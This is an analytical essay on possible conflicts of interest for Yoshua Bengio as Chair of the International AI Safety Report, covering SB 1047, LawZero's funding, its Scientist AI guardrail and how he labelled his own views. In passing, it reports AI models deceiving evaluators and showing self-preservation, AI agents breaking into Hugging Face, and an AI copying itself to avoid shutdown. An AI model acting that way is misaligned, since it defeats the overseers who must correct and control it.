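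Bengio therefore relied on his own considerable reputation, rather than the Report's authority, to support the bill. CalMatters (2024) introduced him as a "frequently-cited AI researcher" when it covered the bill's passage. In May 2025, by contrast, he gave his title as Chair on his slides for a California Assembly committee. By leaving out the title when he supported SB 1047, he kept a relevant fact from legislators, as he had in his December 2023 statement to the US Senate, but naming the Report in a letter demanding a particular law would have been worse.

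In 2025, staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted the Report in an analysis of SB 53. The quoted passage warns that early action on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, and that waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. Both sides of the SB 1047 debate could have cited it, which is some evidence that Bengio's campaign for the bill had not kept the opposing argument out of the Report.

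No member of the Expert Advisory Panel, no government and no opponent of the bill seems to have objected publicly to the Chair's support for it. Lofgren and Eshoo's letter of 19 August and Newsom's veto message did not mention Bengio, and Li had published her article before his reply appeared. The opponents' silence is informative up to a point, because they were campaigning vigorously and had good reason to discredit the bill's most famous supporters. However, few people in Sacramento may have known about the Report, whose only edition was then three months old. Governments' silence is less informative, because officials usually raise such complaints in private and the panel's right to a printed dissent covered only the Report's contents.

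His defenders can also reply that he gained nothing personally, and the public record seems to support them. He worked in Montreal, and a university institute like Mila was very unlikely to train a $100 million model or earn anything from the bill. LawZero would not launch for another ten months. Bengio did write that the bill would encourage research on AI safety, his own field, but he would have shared that benefit with everyone else in the field. He therefore had no direct and material gain, which the IPCC's definition requires.

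This reply answers the accusation of self-interest but not the accusation of partiality, since a person can be partial without standing to gain. If anything, the absence of a reward makes Bengio's campaign better evidence of a strong intellectual commitment, because he must have supported the bill out of belief in it. His defenders would do better to argue that other people checked his judgement, and to support this with drafts or panel comments from the autumn of 2024.

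Bengio could have made that defence easier while still campaigning for the bill. The fight over SB 1047 exposed specific scientific disagreements, such as whether computing power is a good guide to danger, how much risk open release adds, and whether safety tests are mature enough to support legal duties. He could have asked a senior adviser who had taken no side on the bill to settle the wording on those points in the report's first full edition, and said so in print. Hinton and Russell would not have been suitable, because they had signed the same letter.

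## LawZero: a laboratory with a stake in the subject

Since 3 June 2025, when he launched LawZero in Montreal, Bengio has run an organisation devoted to preventing AI catastrophes. He did not run one when he campaigned for SB 1047. LawZero needs donors and governments to believe that advanced AI is dangerous and that better technology could make it safe. The Report informs governments about both questions, so LawZero gives Bengio a much clearer secondary interest than he had before.

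### The laboratory and Scientist AI

LawZero is a nonprofit corporation formed in May 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). It grew out of Mila, which became its operating partner. In its launch statement, LawZero (2025) said it was responding to evidence that leading AI models were developing dangerous behaviours such as deception and self-preservation. Bengio became president and scientific director, with a team of just over 15 researchers. He had raised about $30 million, which he expected to fund about 18 months of basic research, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety*.

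Scientist AI is Bengio's alternative to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Developers train today's models first to imitate human writing and then to give responses that people rate highly. Bengio thinks both stages can give a model goals that nobody intended, such as avoiding shutdown. He would instead train a model to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, without giving it any preference about the outcome. LawZero plans to use this model first as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm. The system would block the action if that probability was above a set limit.

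In April 2026 Bengio told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he could also turn the predictor into a safe agent by asking it which actions would probably achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Wiblin said critics doubt the method would be as sound in practice and fear it will arrive too late because the leading companies are moving fast. He also asked why those companies weren't investing in the idea, since Bengio believes it might make models more capable. Bengio replied that they didn't really understand it, partly because he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept them focused on small changes to their existing methods.

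*Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that by July LawZero had a formal safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe, for an AI that monitors and blocks other models. But Bengio had admitted in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) that few people who work on catastrophic AI risks share his optimism about a technical solution. Scientist AI is therefore a contested proposal on a subject that the Report has to assess.

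### Funding, governance and pay

LawZero's first large addition to its funding was a Gates Foundation grant in August 2025 to help it develop new benchmarks and algorithms. LawZero did not disclose the amount, but the grant brought its total funding above US$35 million, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025).

On 15 January 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a board of six directors, chaired by Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation. The others are Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the former Rolls-Royce chief executive John Rose, Mila's chief executive Valérie Pisano, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, became the first member of a separate advisory council. Bengio was by then co-president with Sam Ramadori,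 the executive director. The board and council's priorities for the year included overseeing LawZero's fundraising.

Government support followed within weeks. On 14 February Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI that identified LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation. Five days later, at a side event to the AI summit in New Delhi, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer" and that LawZero wanted to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*). The Report's organisers presented its second edition at the same summit.

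The sum became public on 16 September 2026. Headlines reported C$300 million, but LawZero (2026) described a commitment of "up to" that amount, so the final figure could be lower. Riehl (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada, built with the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C. Bengio later put the commitment at more than $200 million, presumably in US dollars, about six times what LawZero had raised from donors a year earlier.

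Bengio told Wiblin that building a full-scale model would cost billions, and he wrote in October that LawZero had a plan to secure the money. In September he told an audience in Montreal that he wanted the technology to "leapfrog the frontier models" and strengthen middle powers such as Canada and Germany (Be Giant, *How leaders of Canadian-made AI are working to dampen fears*). LawZero began as a small research group but now hopes to compete with some of the companies whose safeguards the Report assesses.

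There is no public record of whether LawZero pays Bengio. Its announcements list his posts but don't mention a salary, and he is still a full professor at the Université de Montréal. A salary would give him a financial interest in LawZero's success. Even without one, he would care whether the laboratory survived, since he told Wiblin that he spends "basically all the time" on Scientist AI apart from his work on policy.

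### The charge about donors

LawZero named five donors at its launch: Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Future of Life Institute and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife, Wendy. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation manages charitable funds for many individual donors, so the decision to give to LawZero may have been made by a donor who was not named. LawZero did not publish how much each donor gave.

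The charge is that several of these donors favour work on catastrophic risks over work on the harms AI already causes. A laboratory that relies on them might hesitate to conclude that those risks are small. The second edition of the Report narrowed its scope to frontier risks, so a critic could argue that it moved towards the donors' priorities soon after they began funding its Chair's laboratory.

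No named critic seems to have made this argument about the Report. Goldman came close to its first half when she called Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute "existential-risk funders", but she was describing them, not objecting to them.

Bengio's defenders can reply that the donors did not buy his opinions. He had warned the US Senate about loss of control nearly two years before LawZero existed, and the donors most likely chose him because he already agreed with them. The narrower scope also has another plausible source, since Bengio and colleagues traced it to the declaration governments signed at Bletchley, which emphasised safety risks at the frontier of AI. LawZero also listed algorithmic bias among the dangers its research would reduce.

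This reply explains how the relationship began, but not what would happen if Bengio changed his mind. If new evidence had convinced him in late 2025 that loss of control was very unlikely, he could have said so as a professor with little risk. As the head of LawZero, he would have endangered its funding and his colleagues' jobs, which is a real pressure against saying so even if he never felt it.

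Government money has since made LawZero less dependent on its original donors. If Canada and Germany pay most of what they have promised, private donors will have provided a small share of its total funding. But LawZero had not announced any government funding when the report's second edition came out, so the charge about its donors applies more to that edition than it would to a third.

LawZero also adopted its nonprofit form to be "insulated from market and government pressures". A nonprofit has no shareholders, which protects it from one kind of market pressure. It is less clear how the form protects LawZero from pressure by Canada and Germany, which may provide most of its budget. The two governments might want LawZero to emphasise national computing capacity or to avoid criticising their AI policies, though neither has publicly asked for anything like that.

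### What LawZero could gain from the Report

The Report would benefit LawZero only if officials or donors read in it that loss of control is plausible or current safeguards are weak, decided to pay for better safeguards, and chose LawZero over other laboratories. As Chair, Bengio could influence only what they read, but he could influence their two decisions by speaking to funders himself.

Bengio has publicly linked LawZero's funding to how people see the risks of AI. In June 2025, he told Axios that he wasn't worried about future funding because he was certain that more investors now understood the plausible risks. He also named governments, the Report's main readers, as possible backers. Many heads of safety laboratories could truthfully say the same, but Bengio also has the final say over an official assessment of those risks.

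The timing makes the interest stronger. If the first $30 million was enough for about 18 months, it would have run out around the end of 2026, so Bengio was overseeing the second edition while LawZero needed to find its next large backers. Less than three weeks before that edition came out, when LawZero announced its board, Ramadori said LawZero was increasing its fundraising and hiring.

It is less clear whether this interest affected the first full edition, which appeared four months before LawZero's incorporation. Bengio told Wiblin in April 2026 that he had held the intuitions behind Scientist AI for almost two years, or since about the middle of 2024, when that edition was in preparation. He had raised $30 million by June 2025, which usually takes months. He may have been talking to donors before the edition was finished in December 2024, but there is no public evidence that he was.

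There is also no evidence that the Report brought LawZero any money. When Canada and Germany announced their declaration in February 2026, eleven days after the second edition came out, the Canadian government cited computing capacity, research, talent and dependence on foreign technology as its reasons. It introduced Bengio as a Turing Award winner and did not mention the Report. Solomon gave a similar reason in September, when he said that "homegrown innovation like Scientist AI" would strengthen Canada's sovereign AI capacity. By then officials had also seen AI agents break into Hugging Face, which probably did more to persuade them than the Report, a review of existing research.

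LawZero would benefit most if the Report concluded that the risk is serious, existing safeguards are inadequate and new technical methods look promising. LawZero would seem unnecessary if the Report found the danger small, and futile if it found the danger impossible to reduce. Bengio therefore has at least as strong an interest in the Report's account of technical safeguards as in its account of loss of control.

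That interest will grow if he chairs a third edition. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and the first will monitor the actions of other companies' AI. An edition written that year would have to describe how well such monitors work, so Bengio would be overseeing an assessment of a type of product that his own laboratory is developing.

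LawZero's nonprofit form weighs against the charge of self-interest, because Bengio cannot sell shares if a favourable passage raises its reputation. However, a nonprofit still needs money, and one without customers depends especially on persuading funders that its cause is important.

His positions also predate the laboratory, which is good evidence that he would have stressed loss of control without it. If he is biased, LawZero did not create the bias. But an interest can also stop someone from giving up a view, and his statements from 2023 cannot show how willing he would be to give this one up now.

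The number of other people involved is the best protection against Bengio's stake in LawZero influencing the report. The second edition had more than 30 writers, and its reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which would all have reason to object if a draft unfairly dismissed their safeguards. The Canadian AI company Cohere also reviewed it. Cohere's co-founder Aidan Gomez has since called public estimates of the chance of extinction "extremely misleading", and he prefers to focus on cyberattacks and biological weapons. These companies' commercial interests partly offset Bengio's interest in LawZero. But the reviewers could only comment, and the writers and the Chair incorporated their feedback "where appropriate".

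Bengio has recently become less worried about accidental loss of control of AI, the danger LawZero exists to prevent. He told Wiblin that people using AI to seize power now seemed to him even more likely. Someone who wanted only to raise money would be unlikely to say that. But he gave his own research as the reason for the change, which makes LawZero look like a good investment.

Attachment to his work may influence Bengio's judgement more than money does. He has blamed that attachment for his years of ignoring warnings about AI, and he told Wiblin, "It's not money". The same motive could now lead him to overrate the dangers that make his new work important. Wiblin mentioned that critics say this about safety researchers, but said he didn't find it credible. Bengio agreed that people should answer each other's arguments rather than diagnose their motives, and added that the two of them might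 be wrong about the risks. That is a reasonable answer in a debate, but outside checks are still needed because, by his own account, he failed to notice his earlier bias for a long time.

Bengio's stake in LawZero fits the medical committee's definition of a conflict of interest. It may not meet the IPCC's narrower test, because any gain to LawZero would depend on other people's decisions.

### Whether the Report promotes Scientist AI

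The clearest sign that Bengio had used the Report to help LawZero would be a passage recommending Scientist AI over other approaches. The January 2025 edition came out before LawZero existed, so it could not have promoted the laboratory by name. The highlights of the October 2025 Key Update do not mention Scientist AI. The second edition has no chapter or section on Scientist AI, and the closest entry in its table of contents is the general heading "Technical safeguards and monitoring".

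The International AI Safety Report could still mention Scientist AI in a sentence or citation that the contents list doesn't show. Such a mention would be weak evidence of favouritism, because a survey of safeguards could reasonably include a well-funded proposal by one of the field's most cited scientists. A passage that rated Scientist AI above its rivals, or left out the doubts Wiblin described, would be more concerning, and it would then matter a great deal whether Bengio had written or approved the wording.

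The Key Update also treated LawZero's founding claim more cautiously than LawZero did. At its launch, LawZero cited evidence that leading models "are developing" deception and self-preservation. Four months later, the Key Update, published by the UK government, reported that a small number of studies had found models misleading their evaluators. It added that this evidence came mainly from laboratories and left "significant uncertainty" about how models behave in ordinary use. Bengio would have had good reason to omit that qualification if he had been writing for his funders.

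### What the Report discloses

The Report first disclosed Bengio's connection to LawZero in the October 2025 Key Update, its first publication after the laboratory's launch. The update gives his affiliation as "Université de Montréal / LawZero / Mila" in the list of contributors and under his foreword. The second edition does the same. He did not hide the post, and anyone who looked up LawZero would quickly find out what it does.

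The Report lists Bengio's affiliations with LawZero and the university in the same form, although the university has much less at stake in the Report's findings. The listing does not mention that he founded LawZero, that LawZero was looking for government money, or that it was developing a safeguard of the kind the Report assesses.

Neither publication seems to contain declarations of interest. The second edition's front matter lists contributors and reviewers and includes a disclaimer and a statement that the writing team was independent, but it has no section where contributors declare their funding, paid work or board seats. LawZero was not an issue in the same way for the two earlier editions, because Bengio had not yet founded it.

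The same gap exists for other contributors. Readers can see their affiliations but not their grants or consultancies. Charlotte Stix, who helped write the second edition, works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and could benefit if the Report called for better tests. Many of the other contributors work at organisations that raise money for AI research.

A printed affiliation arguably meets the wording of rule 7, on transparency about interests. It serves the rule's purpose less well, since an official in a small ministry is unlikely to research more than 100 contributors. The Chair's interests also need a fuller explanation than a writer's because he, unlike a writer, can decide disputes.

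A short note would have been enough. It could have explained that Bengio founded and leads a nonprofit that develops AI safeguards and seeks government funding, and stated whether the nonprofit pays him and who had the final say on passages about similar methods. If the secretariat already holds such a declaration, publishing it would take little effort and would answer most of the criticism in advance.

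### Overlapping people and institutions

Several people and institutions have a role in both LawZero and the Report.

| Person or institution | Connection to LawZero or Bengio | Role in the Report's second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Mila | Incubated LawZero and became its operating partner | Employs five secretariat staff, one core writer and the Chair's scientific adviser |
| Valérie Pisano | Sits on LawZero's board | None listed, but she runs Mila |
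| Tino Cuéllar | Sits on LawZero's board | Informal reviewer |
| Carnegie Endowment | Cuéllar is its president | Reviewer; employs one writer and one senior adviser |
| Canada and Germany | Committed up to C$300 million to LawZero in September 2026 | Each nominated an expert to the advisory panel |
| UK AI Security Institute | Bengio advises a research project it runs with Canada | Employs nine secretariat staff |

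The connection through Mila matters most. Pisano runs Mila, which employs more than a third of the named secretariat staff, and she sits on LawZero's board, which oversees its fundraising. Many of LawZero's researchers also have ties to Mila, according to Riehl. The secretariat staff at Mila work for a LawZero director. If one of them thought a draft was too favourable to LawZero's approach, they would have to raise the problem with Bengio, who founded both Mila and LawZero, and most people would find that uncomfortable.

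There is no sign that anyone at Mila stayed silent for this reason or changed the text to help LawZero. The secretariat coordinates comments and edits, and the writers are responsible for the content. The larger group of staff, at the UK AI Security Institute, does not answer to Pisano. The organisers could reduce the problem by having the UK staff handle every comment on passages about technical safeguards.

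Cuéllar's case is much weaker. He was one of about 70 informal reviewers, alongside people with very different views of AI, and the second edition does not show what he read or whether anyone accepted his suggestions. LawZero announced his appointment only 19 days before the edition came out, so he may have sent his comments before he joined the board. The Carnegie staff involved in the Report have no known role at LawZero. Their involvement mostly shows that a few institutions do much of the work on AI policy.

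The Canadian and German funding raises a question about who should check the next edition. Both countries nominate experts who review the Chair's drafts, and both now have a stake in his laboratory's success. A nominee is supposed to give only technical feedback, and may know or care nothing about LawZero. Still, someone whose government has committed a large sum to Scientist AI is not the ideal person to check whether the Report overrates it. Experts nominated by the more than 25 other countries could check this without the same difficulty.

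Bengio also sits on the advisory board of a UK-led project on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. Government of Canada (2025) announced that the project would offer researchers grants, computing power and access to venture capital. Canada's AI safety institute contributed $1 million to its UK counterpart for the project, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. The project is based at the UK institute, which also provides most of the Report's secretariat. If LawZero or Mila applied to the project for funding, Bengio would need to stay out of the decision.

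People who depend on Bengio, work with him or fund his laboratory also help to produce or check the Report, but these overlaps do not show that anyone altered the text. The comments on the draft chapter about technical safeguards, and the writers' replies, would be much better evidence. They could show, for example, whether a reviewer asked for a more sceptical account of methods like Scientist AI, and whether Bengio took part in the reply.

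## How he marked his own views off from the report

Bengio does not seem to have published a general statement of when he speaks as Chair and when he speaks for himself. Readers have had to infer this from disclaimers in the Report, his signature on parts of it, where his other writing appeared, and what he or an interviewer said at the time.

### The printed disclaimers

The interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), states in a disclaimer on its copyright page that it "does not represent the views of the Chair", of any individual writer or adviser, or of the governments that supported it. The same paragraph gives the Chair ultimate responsibility for the document. The UK government repeated both statements in the January 2025 edition.

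The two statements are compatible, since a newspaper editor can be responsible for a paper without agreeing with every column. Taken literally, though, the first statement is odd, because a scientist who has overseen a review from beginning to end presumably agrees with much of it. The second edition, of February 2026, states more carefully that the text "does not necessarily represent" his views. This is more accurate, but it drops the flat denial that might have reassured a sceptical government.

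A bigger weakness is that the disclaimers only warn readers of the Report not to treat its text as Bengio's opinion. A legislator looking at his slides, or at his name under a call for red lines, needs the opposite warning, that his opinions are not the Report's findings. A sentence such as "The Chair's public statements on policy are his own" would have been enough.

Since October 2025 the editions have also stated that members of the Expert Advisory Panel gave only technical feedback and do not endorse any policy. A minister whose nominee commented on a draft can point to this statement if someone claims that the country supports a particular measure. Nothing suggests that the letters Bengio signed that autumn prompted the change. The editions included no similar statement about him as Chair, although he was the one campaigning.

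Some of the wording that looks new in the second edition appeared earlier. In January 2025 the Report already said it did not recommend "specific policies", although the stricter rule 11 still applied to that edition. Both early editions also said that the independent experts, led by the Chair, collectively had "full discretion" over the content. Rule 17 was still in force then, so the phrase probably never meant that the writers could overrule the Chair.

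### Signed notes inside the Report

Bengio writes in the first person in several places in the Report, always under his own name or title. Government ministers also wrote in their own names. South Korea's science minister headed his foreword to the interim edition "A critical step forward and a Call to Action on AI Safety", and in the January 2025 edition the British and French ministers promised to support "bold and ambitious action". Bengio's forewords are milder than the ministers', and readers of official reports are used to signed forewords that don't represent the whole document.

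His Chair's note in the interim edition comes after the conclusion and is mostly about procedure. He admitted that lack of time had left important issues "unaddressed or only covered briefly", and he wanted the next edition to cover more research, judge the quality of individual studies more explicitly, and discuss the environment and unequal access to AI in more detail. He also defended the decision to cover only general-purpose AI, systems that can do many kinds of task. He gave no opinion on how dangerous AI is. A chair ought to explain choices like these, and by signing the note he made clear that he was responsible for them.

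Bengio wrote that the team had intentionally excluded input from private sector representatives "to avoid conflicts of interest". He and the secretariat were thus willing to exclude people because of their affiliation, without showing that anyone had behaved badly. He planned to relax this rule for the next edition because companies do much of the relevant research, and that edition's reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Still, the standard he applied to companies in May 2024 is stricter than anything the Report has published about his own post at LawZero.

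The Chair's note of January 2025 is a harder case because it concerns the evidence. After the writers finished on 5 December 2024, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio described them in the note, which was placed before the Report's key findings. He wrote that o3 had done much better than earlier models on difficult tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science, including a breakthrough on one abstract reasoning test that "many experts, including myself" had until recently thought out of reach. He inferred that progress might stay fast or accelerate, and that giving a model more computing power for each problem might overcome earlier limits.

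He then told readers to keep these gains in mind when they read the Report's risk assessments. In effect, one person was changing how officials would read the work of 96 experts after it was written. The note does not mention any review by the writers or the Expert Advisory Panel, though they may well have seen it. It is also unclear whether he would have added a note if the new model had been disappointing.

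The note's content is careful, however. Bengio pointed out that there was no public information about how o3 performed on open-ended, real-world tasks, that its abilities could also help with defence, and that nothing yet confirmed or ruled out major new risks. He came closest to advocacy when he called research on the safety implications "an urgent priority", which is a view about research rather than law. His main inference has also held up. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026).

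The Report would have been out of date on publication if it had left out o3, so some kind of late note was justified. The organisers have since found a better method, the Key Updates, in which a team of writers covers new developments between editions.

### His blog posts of 2024

Bengio could most easily speak for himself on his own website, but even there he did not always keep his views separate from the report's. In his post on the interim edition, he wrote that, "as requested", the Report made no policy recommendations. He then listed its main takeaways, the last of which was that "we should take advantage of our collective agency" as soon as possible, given how uncertain the arrival of human-level AI is. The interim edition's executive summary concludes only that the decisions of societies and governments will determine the future of AI.

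The interim edition's conclusion comes closer to his wording. It cites the precautionary principle, the idea that serious possible harm justifies action before proof, as grounds for "an urgent need to broker consensus" and to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. The urgency in Bengio's own statements therefore also appears in the report, but the passage is unsigned, and readers can't tell whether the writers or the Chair wanted it there.

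He argued from the same principle at much greater length in July 2024, when he replied on his website to 13 objections to taking AI safety seriously. He said that nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human AI behave as its developers intend, and that a mistake could lead to human extinction. He therefore wanted very strong evidence from anyone who says there is nothing to worry about, and he thought his opponents mostly offered intuitions. Some objected that his argument resembles Pascal's wager, where a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. Bengio replied that the chance is not tiny, citing a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%.

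Bengio defined "the report" near the beginning to mean the interim edition and referred readers to it seven more times. Most of these references are fair. He cited it for the range of risks, for research on how AI systems might acquire dangerous goals, and for experts' disagreements about what current systems can do. He also told readers that its diversity of views on loss of control illustrated the scientific uncertainty.

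The post goes far beyond the Report in what it concludes from that uncertainty. The interim edition found no consensus on how likely the worst outcomes were, and it did not assign a burden of proof to either side. Bengio did, and he supported a list of measures:

- international treaties, perhaps enforced through advanced chips that run only approved code
- government control over whether companies may openly release the most capable models
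- seats for civil society and independent scientists on the boards of AI companies
- competing nonprofit organisations to design safety tests and guardrails that regulators could rely on

Eleven months later he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that designs guardrails. The suggestion is too general to show that he meant it to help his own laboratory, but it is an early sign of the close fit between his policy views and his later work.

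Bengio introduced all this as "my latest thinking" on a personal site, so a careful reader would not mistake it for an official text. But he did not add that the Report takes no position on his conclusions. He cites "the report" so often in support of individual steps that someone could easily think it supports the whole argument.

His most awkward reference to the Report is in the passage on treaties, where he wrote that a treaty would require governments to truly understand the risks, and that syntheses of the science like the Report would help. That is reasonable, since good evidence helps any negotiation. But a government that opposes a treaty would learn from this passage that the Chair regarded a policy-neutral review as useful groundwork for a policy he favoured.

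### Interviews and launch events

Bengio could control the wording of his blog, but in interviews he depended on journalists to report which role he was speaking in. In its interview of 3 February 2026, the day the report's second edition came out, Transformer labelled two of his answers as given in his role as a researcher, not as Chair.

| Subject | Role given in the article | His answer |
|---|---|---|
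| Signs of deception and cheating in AI models | None; introduced as Chair | People can't be "in total denial" now that there is empirical evidence |
| Progress in managing the risks | None; introduced as Chair | Too slow, which puts the ball in policymakers' hands |
| Prospects for the summit in India | None; introduced as Chair | No treaties, but useful informal coordination |
| **Whether countries will agree on rules** | **Researcher** | Increasingly hopeful, because an agreement is in their rational interest, as it was for nuclear risks |
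| Use of AI to entrench economic or political power | Unclear | It gets less attention than it deserves |
| **Whether anyone will solve alignment in time** | **Researcher** | "I really don't know" |

The division mostly makes sense. The Report does not recommend an international agreement, so Bengio's optimism about one was his own. His answer on alignment was a personal forecast, and he then described his own efforts to solve alignment. The article does not mention that he runs a laboratory, LawZero, for that purpose.

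Bengio's remark about the ball being in policymakers' hands was the closest he came to calling for action, but it was not labelled as his personal view. It supplied the headline, directly above a line identifying him as the Report's Chair. He can defend the remark, because he named no policy and the Report exists to inform policymakers. But telling them they must now act goes further than presenting evidence, and busy readers are most likely to remember the headline. His comments on power come right after a labelled answer, and it is impossible to tell whether the label was meant to cover them. The labels are also in the journalist's words, so it isn't clear how far Bengio himself insisted on them.

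Seventeen days later he took part in a session on the Report at the summit in India. According to the automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), he explained what he meant by scientific rigour. He said that scientists should put in official writing only what they are sure of, and that they need colleagues to catch them when they go too far, because any individual can be biased, including himself ("I am. Everyone is.").

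Bengio also proposed adding a step between the Report and political decisions. Scientists would set out reasonable policy options, including doing nothing, and describe the likely consequences of each without recommending one. This role fits Pielke's idea of an honest broker. The extra step would also make the Chair's own opinions matter more, because deciding which options count as reasonable has more political influence than summarising studies.

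Near the end, a member of the audience asked about countries that want to control their own AI. Bengio answered that "eventually we will need international agreements", along with technology to verify them, and that this was the only kind of world in which he would want his children to live. Transformer had labelled nearly the same opinion as that of a researcher, but at this event about the Report he gave it without a label. The answer was spontaneous and few people would object to it, but it shows how easily a speaker can forget the label.

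### Speaking for the UN panel

When the UN panel's preliminary report appeared on 1 July 2026, Bengio made a strong claim in his official role as co-chair. He said in the press release (United Nations, 2026) that, as AI becomes more capable, science "currently cannot guarantee" that it will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or because of malicious users. This claim can be compared directly with the report.

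That sentence combines separate statements from the executive summary of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but does not itself appear there. The panel wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and that evidence of violations is accumulating. It also wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and gave malicious use by novices as an example. Bengio applied the panel's point about missing guarantees to catastrophe instead of to obeying instructions.

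The step is logically sound, because if nobody can guarantee that an AI will follow instructions, and disobedience might end in disaster, then nobody can guarantee against disaster. The interim edition of the AI Safety Report had made a similar point two years earlier, finding that "no existing techniques currently provide quantitative guarantees" about the safety of advanced systems. But Bengio's version is more alarming, because many listeners will hear a statement about missing proof as a statement about probability. Nobody can strictly guarantee that a new aircraft won't crash, either. The likelihood of harm is what matters, and his sentence doesn't include an estimate of it.

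He therefore summarized the panel's findings fairly, though with a campaigner's emphasis, and did not present his own opinion as the panel's. He was also entitled to speak for the panel's document in a way that he is not for the AI Safety Report. The UN panel's disclaimer commits its members to broad agreement with the findings, though not with every point, while the AI Safety Report's disclaimers separate the text from the Chair's views.

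At the press conference that day, Bengio kept closer to the panel's wording and refused several times to recommend policies. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence, according to the UN's automatic transcript.

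An AFP reporter then asked whether this was a mistake, since decades of neutral climate reports had not been enough and many of their authors had become campaigners. Bengio answered that truth and preferences are different kinds of thing, and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". The UN therefore keeps the scientific panel apart from the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss policy. He added that many scientists, including him and Ressa, are active in policy discussions outside the UN.

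His principle keeps the report's documents and meetings separate from his advocacy, while letting the same person take part in both. The position is coherent and he stated it openly, but it doesn't address the InterAcademy Council's objection that audiences may ignore such labels.

At the press conference, Bengio's own views were sometimes hard to separate from the report. A Reuters reporter suggested that if no single country in the Global South could cope alone, some broader initiative would be necessary. "I didn't say it, but yeah," Bengio replied. He also said that "as a researcher" he was agnostic about whether AI would soon start to design its own much better successors, and a moment later that his role was to warn that this could happen and that "we're not ready". Before one appeal to citizens, Ressa said that she was not speaking as a panel chair.

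The co-chairs put their strongest opinions in a separate joint message. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* (2026) quotes them as writing that the race for advantage was creating risks "whose magnitude is grossly underestimated", and that AI was becoming "a weapon and a tool of domination". The panel's more restrained executive summary warns that concentrated AI capabilities "could enable authoritarian capture". At the press conference, Ressa explained the difference by describing the report as the minimum on which all 40 members agreed.

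Publishing the message separately was the right decision, and the UN's press release called it "personal". But the message's title omits that word on the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, where the UN lists the message among the report's resources. A Media Rights Agenda article about the panel's findings attributed the message simply to the co-chairs.

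## Whether the report's text follows his views

Bengio's disclaimers and labels would matter little if his opinions had shaped the Report's unsigned text. In December 2023, five weeks after becoming Chair, he gave the US Senate his views on loss of control, the pace of AI progress, the open release of models and the burden of proving safety. The Report's editions cover all four subjects, so readers can compare their wording with his.

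| Question | Bengio, December 2023 | Interim edition, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Catastrophe "a distinct possibility" | Likelihood "highly contentious" | Opinions run from "implausible" to "likely to occur" | Longest section in the chapter on risks |
| Pace of progress | Human-level AI in a few years to a few decades | Slow, rapid or extremely rapid | "Anything from slow to extremely rapid" | May slow, continue or "accelerate dramatically" by 2030 |
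| Open release | A regulator should decide | No overall assessment | Judge the "marginal" risk | Topic moves to the chapter on risk management |
| Proof of safety | The developer's job | Describes how other industries do it | Lists two approaches without choosing | Notes that most risk management is voluntary |

### Loss of control

The Report's explanation of how people might lose control of AI is close to Bengio's own. He had told senators that someone might deliberately build an AI to preserve itself, that training might produce goals nobody intended, and that organisations might gradually hand over decisions to keep up with competitors. The interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, described versions of all three routes. That doesn't show the ideas came from him, because they are old. The interim edition traced the concern to the computing pioneers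 Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener.

The interim report's writers were much less confident than Bengio that the theory applies to real AI systems. Bengio had written that, according to theoretical results, an AI trained with rewards will take control of those rewards if it is capable enough. The writers warned that it was "not straightforward" to draw conclusions about the real world from mathematical work on AI agents. Most of that work assumes an AI with a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers have a lot of influence over their systems' goals. The writers also mentioned evidence, which Bengio had left out, that better training and oversight had made some of the more capable recent systems easier to control.

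Bengio's Senate statement and the Report's interim edition both compare AI to malicious software, but for nearly opposite purposes. Bengio warned that an AI trying to avoid shutdown might copy itself around the world "like computer worms". The interim edition uses computer viruses to argue that losing control of some AI systems need not be catastrophic, since viruses have long spread almost irreversibly "without causing the internet to collapse". If Bengio had wanted the Report to repeat his statement, he would have had good reason to cut this passage.

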